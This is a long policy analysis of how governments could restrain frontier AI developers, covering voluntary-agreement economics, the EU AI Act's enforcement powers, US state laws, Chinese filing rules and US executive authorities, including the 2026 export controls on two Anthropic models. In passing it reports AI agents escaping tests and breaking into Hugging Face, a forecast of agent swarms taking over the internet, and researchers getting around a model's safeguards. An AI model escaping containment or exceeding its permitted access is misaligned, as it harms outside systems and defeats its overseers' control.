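In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli analyze when a legislative threat will make a firm restrain itself. In their model, a regulator offers a polluting firm a voluntary measure. If the firm refuses, the legislature may or may not impose a mandatory one. The firm accepts if the voluntary measure costs no more than the cost of the mandatory one multiplied by the probability that it is imposed.

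Suppose a voluntary measure would cost an AI developer 3, a mandate would cost it 10, and the developer puts the chance of a mandate at 0.4. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the developer accepts the voluntary measure, which costs 1 less. If the chance fell below 0.3, it would refuse. At a probability of 0.4, the regulator can't get a voluntary measure that costs the developer more than 4, even if the public needs a stronger one. And if the developer has the stronger bargaining position, it can hold out for the weakest measure that the regulator would accept rather than rely on the legislature to pass a mandate.

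Free riding becomes possible when there are several firms. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Na Li Dawson and Segerson, 2008) studies a threat that depends on what the industry achieves as a whole. Suppose five developers face the costs above, and the government will drop the mandate if at least four of them adopt the measure. The table gives the expected cost to one developer, assuming that money spent on a failed voluntary effort does not count towards the mandate.

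| Other developers that join | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3 | 0 | Stay out |
| Three | 3 | 4 | Join |
| Two or fewer | 7 | 4 | Stay out |

If four have joined, the fifth has no reason to join, because the mandate has already gone away. None of the four has reason to leave, because that would bring it back. The likely result is that four join and the fifth free-rides, although nobody joining is also a stable outcome. Dawson and Segerson found much the same in their general model, where enough firms take part to meet the target and the rest benefit at their expense.

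If one polluter stays out of a voluntary agreement, the result is unfair and somewhat wasteful, but the river still gets cleaner. Catastrophic risk from AI may not add up in the same way, because four cautious developers can't offset a disaster at the fifth. The developer that stays out may well be the one that cares least about safety. In November, Amodei similarly argued that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. The government could threaten to impose a mandate unless all five join, but any one of them could then subject the other four to it by refusing.

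Competition makes voluntary restraint even harder. Suppose each developer that joins the agreement also loses business worth 2 to a rival that stays out. Joining then costs 5, more than the expected cost of the mandate, so the agreement collapses unless the chance of a mandate rises above 0.5. If a mandate binds all five developers, none of them loses business this way to a domestic rival. So the stronger the competition in an industry, the less likely a threat is to work and the better the case for imposing a rule.

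### Penalties on a whole group

Sometimes a regulator can measure the total harm but can't tell who caused it. When fertiliser runs off many farms into one lake, officials can test the water without knowing whose fertiliser is in it. Economists have proposed making every farmer pay according to the total pollution, so that each has a reason to cut back.

In *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards* (2002), John Spraggon tested such schemes in the laboratory. Participants in small groups made private decisions that earned them money but added to the group's pollution. In one scheme, everyone paid a charge for each unit of group pollution above a target and received a payment for each unit below it. This brought the groups close to the target on average. Fining everyone a fixed amount whenever the group missed the target worked much less well. Under a fixed fine,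 a participant who expects the group to miss the target gains nothing from restraint, which is also the problem in the bottom row of the table. Even when a group reached the target, some members had cut back more than their share while others took advantage of them.

The experiment offers only modest support for collective penalties on AI developers. Its participants played for small sums and could not lobby the experimenter to change the rules. Investigators can also usually find out whose model did something, as they could at Hugging Face, and an individual sanction is then fairer and gives better incentives. Group penalties would make more sense for harm that nobody could trace, such as an attack by an unidentified model.

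### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes the best-known case of an industry policing itself because of a shared threat. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear plant operators believed that another serious accident at any of them could end the whole industry. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which included staff from other utilities, visited and graded each plant. The chief executives learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting, where a bad grade was embarrassing.

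Rees credited INPO with a large improvement in how the industry ran its plants, and emergency shutdowns of reactors became much less common in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also issuing new requirements to every plant. Rees did not think peer pressure was enough. INPO spent years urging Philadelphia Electric to improve its management of the Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism carried more weight after the shutdown. It pressed the company's board for change, and senior executives left.

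Like the utilities, AI developers are few, and an accident at one affects how people see the others. But most utilities at the time had local monopolies, so they could show a neighbour how to run a plant better without losing customers to it. An AI developer that shares what it knows about training may be helping a competitor. An INPO for AI could probably share reports of accidents and near misses, but it would find it much harder to make its members slow down, and would need the backing of a regulator that could force them to.

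### The case for acting against one firm

Opponents of sector-wide restraint can reply that liability would be enough. If a developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has less reason to rush, whatever its rivals do. Draft versions of a Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to WLRN. Even Amodei wants companies that comply with his proposed rules to remain civilly liable if they fail to take due care, Mynavi News reported. Unlike a moratorium, liability also leaves careful developers free to continue.

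Punishing the developer at fault works less well for very large harms. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio complains, with some justification, that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast. But few companies could pay for even a fraction of such damage, and if a smaller disaster would already bankrupt a developer, it has no further financial reason to guard against a larger one. Compensation is also no use when the harm is irreversible.

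Targeted action before any harm occurs is a stronger alternative, and the US government has already tried it. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune. Such measures stop only the product that worries officials. They are less suitable when the problem is the pace of the whole industry, because stopping one developer could let its competitors overtake it.

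Shared restraint might also benefit incumbents. Il Foglio considers Amodei's plan a standard attempt to raise rivals' costs, since Anthropic gains an advantage when the state imposes on others a rule it already follows. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's term "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who profit from a rule and people who want it on moral grounds. The American Conservative expects such rules to stifle new companies that can't afford to comply. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

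Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which answers part of this objection because small firms would escape the burden. But a firm just behind the leaders would face the rules once it caught up, and limiting everyone's pace tends to keep firms in their current order. The objection is stronger against a pact that the companies write themselves than against a rule that an independent regulator writes. It also concerns motives, but a measure can be necessary even if a company profits from it. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but still doesn't want Amodei to set the pace.

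President Trump rejected the slowdown altogether. On 14 September he asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax. The New Indian Express points out that the economist George Stigler had answered the question decades earlier by arguing that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. Their leaders may therefore ask for rules they expect to survive.

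Trump's opposition also affects what developers are likely to volunteer. Later that month he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord of largely voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors to assess safety, and he has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In the Segerson-Miceli example, a developer that puts the chance of a mandate at 0.1 will accept nothing that costs more than 1, and auditors may be about as much as developers would accept under so weak a threat. Democrats will take control of Congress in 2027, which might raise the chance of a mandate. But AP found no clear consensus there on what a law should contain, and a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

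## What do AI laws in force allow regulators to order?

Most AI laws in force let a regulator demand information from a developer or fine it for a breach, but not stop its work. The European Union's AI Act also allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to have a model taken off the market, possibly even when the developer has broken no rule. But the Commission would have to do this one developer at a time, because the Act does not let it declare a halt for all of them.

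The EU's AI Act applies to "providers", companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

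### From an alert to a fine

The mildest power belongs to a scientific panel. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the panel alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel, and at least a simple majority of them must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). An alert concerns one model and does not require a breach. It places no duty on the provider, but the Commission can respond with its other powers.

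Under Article 91, the Commission can require an individual provider to hand over documents and other information. The usual purpose is to check compliance, so officials do not need to suspect a breach first.

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, even without a breach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and provides for access to source code, weights and anything else that the provider's employees can access. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have similar access at every frontier developer, whereas the Commission must choose a particular model and give its reasons.

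The strongest powers are in *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with its basic duties, such as documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
- restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

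A "request" is closer to an order than it sounds, because the Commission can fine a provider for refusing. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider intentionally or negligently committed a breach, such as failing to comply with a request. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

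### Can the Commission withdraw a model that complies?

The wording of Article 93 of the EU AI Act suggests that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model without finding a breach. The Commission can demand mitigation only after an evaluation, but the only condition on these harsher measures is that they be "necessary and appropriate". A provider could reply that the drafters can't have meant the harshest measures to be the easiest to use. It could also invoke the principle of proportionality, which limits everything EU institutions do. The best reading may be that the Commission needs good evidence of a serious danger but not a breach.

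The Commission also has a narrower emergency procedure, which lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can use these measures, which include keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. But the implementing regulation also requires a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act, so the Commission could not use the procedure against a dangerous model whose provider has complied. A provider might also challenge the procedure, because the Commission created it under two articles that authorise detailed rules on evaluations and fines but do not mention interim measures.

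An ordinary request under Article 93 could still be fairly quick. Article 94 gives providers the hearing rights in the EU's market surveillance law, which normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond but lets authorities act sooner in urgent cases.

A larger limitation is that restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's place on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would struggle to use these powers to order a halt to training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and withdrawing a product would not have prevented that. Recall also achieves little once a developer has published a model's weights, because other people keep their copies.

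The Commission takes a broader view of its reach. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Providers do have duties before release, such as notifying the Commission when they know they are developing a model in the top tier, but a duty to notify is a weak basis for ordering them to stop.

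### Provisions that reach every provider

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, to help providers show that they comply with the Act. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may set common rules for all providers through an implementing act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. This is the closest the Act comes to a sector-wide reserve power, and it resembles the Australian power over industry codes.

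The condition is not currently met. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the code satisfied the relevant articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the AI Office must keep evaluating the code, and it could reasonably change its mind if companies that followed the code kept having serious incidents.

Common rules could only set out how providers must meet duties that the Act already imposes. They could probably specify how every developer of a systemic-risk model must isolate a hacking test, since this falls under the existing duties to reduce risk and maintain security, but they could not create a new duty to stop training. Representatives of the member states would also have to vote on the draft, and the Act lacks the fast-track procedure that some other EU laws provide for emergencies.

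The Commission can also take the milder step of approving a code and giving it "general validity" across the EU, according to *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list from the Portuguese government. That would confirm the code as an accepted way to show compliance, but companies could still show it in other ways.

Under Articles 51 and 52, the European Commission can change the thresholds and criteria for systemic risk by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission could raise or lower the computing threshold, whereas officials could only raise the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. A lower threshold would bring more companies under the stricter duties on the same day. The Commission can also designate an individual model below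 the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. Neither a threshold change nor a designation would require anyone to stop work.

Article 5 bans certain practices outright, including some kinds of social scoring. The bans apply to everyone, without officials first having to find a breach or a danger. But the Commission cannot add new bans by itself.

In 2026, Parliament and the Council added bans to the AI Act through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new bans cover AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026) gives the reasons for them. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This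 took about eight months even though EU institutions fast-tracked it, and the new bans apply only from 2 December 2026. A ban on a type of training would have to go through the same legislative procedure and would probably face much more opposition.

### Does the EU have a sector-wide reserve power?

| Power | Who it addresses | Does it need a breach? | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alert (90) | The AI Office, about one model | No | A majority vote of the panel |
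| Information request (91) | One provider | No | The deadline for a reply |
| Evaluation (92) | One provider | Not to investigate systemic risk | Consulting member states' representatives; testing |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (93) | One provider for each request | The text names none | A hearing, usually at least ten working days |
| Fine (101) | One provider | Yes, with intent or negligence | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply |
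| Common rules (56) | Every provider with the duties concerned | No, but the code must be inadequate | A vote of member states |
| New thresholds (51, 52) | A class of providers | No | Three to six months for objections |
| New prohibition (5) | Everyone | No | New legislation |

The EU has a reserve power to make existing duties more specific across the sector, but no power to halt the sector. The powers that can be used quickly apply to one company at a time, while those that cover every company take months to use.

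The Commission could try to combine them by sending the same Article 93 request to every provider. If it found that a common training method made models likely to attack outside systems, it could ask each developer that uses the method to withdraw its models. The article doesn't limit how many requests the Commission can send at once. This would come close to a moratorium on selling such models in the EU. But, as with separate emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, the evidence might not be strong enough for every developer, particularly one that had modified the method. Developers could also keep training and selling models outside the EU.

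### Systems that comply but are still dangerous

Article 82 of the Act explicitly allows regulators to order measures without a breach. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which are mostly products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices. If a national authority finds that such a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company to remove the risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*. The company must then correct every affected system it has on the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 82*. The Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified.

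In Article 82, EU legislators accepted that a company may have to change its product even if it obeys every rule. That supports reading Article 93 as also covering compliant companies, although a provider could argue that legislators would have said so explicitly, as they did in Article 82. Article 82 is not sector-wide either, since each measure concerns one company's system.

The omnibus postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 82 is in a different chapter, so it still appears to apply from 2 August 2026. However, authorities can do little with it before December 2027, because no high-risk requirements apply until then.

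### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office spent a year in informal talks with providers before it had enforcement powers. The European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when they are not sufficient. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a similar approach for the base of their enforcement pyramid.

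On 29 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Another, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined the informal talks. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

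Press reports tend to conflate the two sets of requests. عرب 48 reports that the Commission is reviewing the safety measures of more than 30 firms, but if Mondaq is right, that figure is for the copyright requests. Far fewer developers may have received safety questions.

The requests followed the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and the Commission was building secure facilities to test models itself. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. A request does not mean a company has done anything wrong, though it may be the first step towards an investigation.

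The Commission has already used the method of identical orders by sending similar questions to many companies, but it did so with one of its mildest powers. It seems inclined to continue this way. Just before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was expected to start with problems widespread among all providers.

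Evaluating many models at once would take far more people than writing to their developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the Office lacks the staff to gather evidence on each developer, it will struggle to justify a separate withdrawal request to each.

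### California, New York and Illinois

American states have adopted much weaker powers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has approved SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the three laws and finds that New York's and Illinois's share the core requirement of SB 53, that developers publish a safety framework. This standing rule covers every developer above a threshold, so it is sector-wide, but a developer can comply and keep training models.

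The penalties apply to individual companies that break the rules. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's, and $3 million for later ones. Both states' maximums are small compared with the value to a company with billions in revenue of releasing a model a few weeks earlier, and unlike EU fines, they don't increase with the company's size.

The states differ most on audits. Illinois requires developers to have an outside evaluation. California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it after disagreement, which in New York included fierce opposition. Developers in those two states only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. An auditor in Illinois might find a danger that a developer had missed or played down, but the state would have no power to order a shutdown.

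None of the three laws contains a shutdown provision. California came closest in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS calls this one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The later laws passed partly because they stayed close to existing industry practice. This suggests that a state power to halt development would be very hard to pass. Congress could also override state laws.

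### China's control over release

In practice, a company has to satisfy China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it launches a chatbot to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can suspend its service when the case is serious or the provider refuses to correct the problem.

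The regulator also runs enforcement campaigns, spending a few months looking for one kind of violation across the whole internet. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included services that had skipped the filing procedure. Although a campaign covers the whole sector, the regulator penalizes only violators.

The filing system gives the government more leverage over companies that have done nothing wrong. Officials have a list of the services and control new entries, so they could delay every launch by processing filings more slowly, without declaring a moratorium. But the Interim Measures do not cover AI that a company researches or uses internally without offering it to the public in mainland China. Like the EU's market powers, they would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model and keeping it in-house.

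### Elsewhere, officials can test but rarely act

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own but have some influence over how companies sell and use AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI in these jurisdictions have the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

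Sixteen of the twenty surveyed address at least three of the survey's four topics: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions target a system's uses nearly four times as often as its capabilities. When a law prohibits only uses, a regulator generally has to wait for someone to misuse a model, which is too late if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

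The survey is a working paper that leaves out the United States and China, and its data are from 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different sample of 24 countries. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were less prepared for verification and accountability, and fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI.

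Schwab and colleagues also discuss policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that countries without frontier developers should focus on how companies deploy AI, since they have little hope of constraining its development. He is probably right about training, which happens outside their jurisdiction. But a country with a large market could still give its evaluators the power to bar a dangerous model from that market, and a developer might change the model rather than lose those customers.

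## Can the US executive already compel the whole sector?

No federal statute plainly allows the president to halt all frontier AI training. But several older laws, written for war production, foreign trade and communications, give the executive branch broad powers that it can use at short notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic, which then switched off two of its models worldwide. Under existing law the executive could probably collect information from every developer and restrict foreigners' access to some of what they build. Stopping training inside the United States would be much harder.

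### Four laws written for other purposes

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep the military supplied. The Act lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before any others. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence, which could affect a whole industry at once. To control the general civilian market for a material, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market.

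A president might use the allocation power to reserve most of the country's AI chips and data centres for defence work, leaving little for training new models. This would resemble the AI Futures Project's proposal to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models. But Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, and using it to prevent production would be hard to justify. Most of its powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

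The Act also lets the government demand information from industry, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used this authority across the sector in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from every company training, or intending to train, a general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of tests that tried to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The duty did not depend on a breach, and a company that reported could continue training.

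President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Commerce had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finished it. The rescission ended the instruction to collect reports, and with it the government's main compulsory source of information about planned training. It did not change the Act, so a later president could restore the duty as long as the temporary powers were in force.

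Export control law is the second possibility. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add an item to a control list, which binds every exporter, or send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of some advanced models to the control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

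A list control could cover every frontier model, but it would restrict exports, not training. It might still disrupt training indirectly, because the rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a control on weights would therefore apply to a developer's own foreign researchers, possibly including those needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

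The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is broader in some ways. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he can regulate or prohibit many transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This power covers everyone under US jurisdiction. Since January 2025, for instance, a Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The act is much harder to apply to an American company training a model on its own servers. The government could point to the company's foreign investors, or to foreign spies who might steal the weights, but a danger that arises inside an American laboratory is hard to call a foreign threat.

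IEEPA also contains the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that a model and its outputs arguably qualify, and that IEEPA is a weaker basis than export control law for restricting access to models.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. In a national emergency, the president can close radio stations. If there is a war or threat of war, he can also close facilities for wire communication or put them under government control. Government lawyers might argue that these facilities include the connections between data centres and the internet. An order could then cut off users of every AI service at once, though it would probably cut off much else too. Training could continue inside a disconnected data centre, unless a court accepted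 that the cables between the chips were also a communication facility.

### How Commerce restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

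At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

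The two sides disagreed about almost everything that led to the letter. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

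Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in disputing the claim they addressed. If the results are right, restricting two models did little to keep the capability from foreign users.

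The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick cited promises about security and future releases in his letter withdrawing the controls. Officials thus used restrictions on two models to obtain commitments about future ones.

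### Was access to a model an export?

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter was much broader and covered every foreign person in the world.

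It also assumed that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS had taken a different view of cloud software, and Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies still rely on. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

The government might reply that access lets a foreign competitor extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds little support for this argument in the rules on ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes finished programs, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from them.

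Rozenshtein alternatively suggests that some individual answers might be controlled technology, such as those that explain how to carry out a cyberattack. This avoids the question of access, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models, not particular answers, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so weak that nothing less than a complete ban would suffice.

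Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the statute requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one for such letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

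No court settled these questions while the controls were in force. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency, so a company generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

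### One company under order, the others on notice

The letter was an individual emergency order, since it named one company and two models and did not allege that Anthropic had broken a rule. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. The measure looks partly like a punishment, because the officials complained about Anthropic's attitude and the administration had earlier labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

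It nevertheless influenced at least one competitor. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI agreed but objected to this becoming the normal procedure. The government did not order OpenAI to comply, but the whole industry had already seen what happened to Anthropic. When a congressman asked how BIS could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". This is the kind of agency threat Wu described, and the Anthropic case made it credible.

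BIS could extend the measure to the whole sector in two ways. It could send the same letter to every developer, and any that couldn't check nationality would have to shut its model down for Americans too. Or, as Mayer Brown suggests, it could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a temporary category of the export list, which would bind every company whose model had those features. The second option would be more even-handed and easier to predict. Both would depend on the same disputed idea of an export, and neither would directly forbid training.

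### What courts would make of a halt to training

If the president ordered every company in the United States to stop training models above 10²⁶ operations, the closest precedent would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures of property at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the Act's conditions.

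Courts today tend to follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's wishes. Truman's seizure fell in the weakest category because Congress had considered and rejected a similar seizure power in 1947. An AI halt without statutory support would probably fall in the uncertain category. Congress has not yet passed the bills before it that would authorise orders against developers, but that is different from rejecting them. Even so, the president would be commanding private companies inside the country, where the Court was least willing to defer to Truman.

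The president would therefore want to cite a statute, and would then meet the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Court used this reasoning in three cases that all concerned measures binding a large class:

- In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), it blocked a national moratorium on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The health authorities had relied on a 1944 law about preventing disease, which gave examples such as fumigation and pest extermination.
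- In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), it blocked an emergency rule that employers with at least 100 workers must have them vaccinated or regularly tested. The workplace safety agency could regulate dangers of the job, but not a general danger that people also faced at home.
- In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an old provision on power plant emissions did not let the environmental agency push the whole electricity industry from coal towards cleaner sources.

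A halt based on the Defense Production Act would most resemble the eviction case. The government would again be using an old law with a familiar purpose to justify a moratorium that Congress never discussed when passing it. The government could argue that the halt would apply to only five to ten companies, whereas the eviction ban affected millions of landlords and tenants. But the doctrine concerns the importance of the decision as well as the number of parties, and investors and customers throughout the economy depend on those companies.

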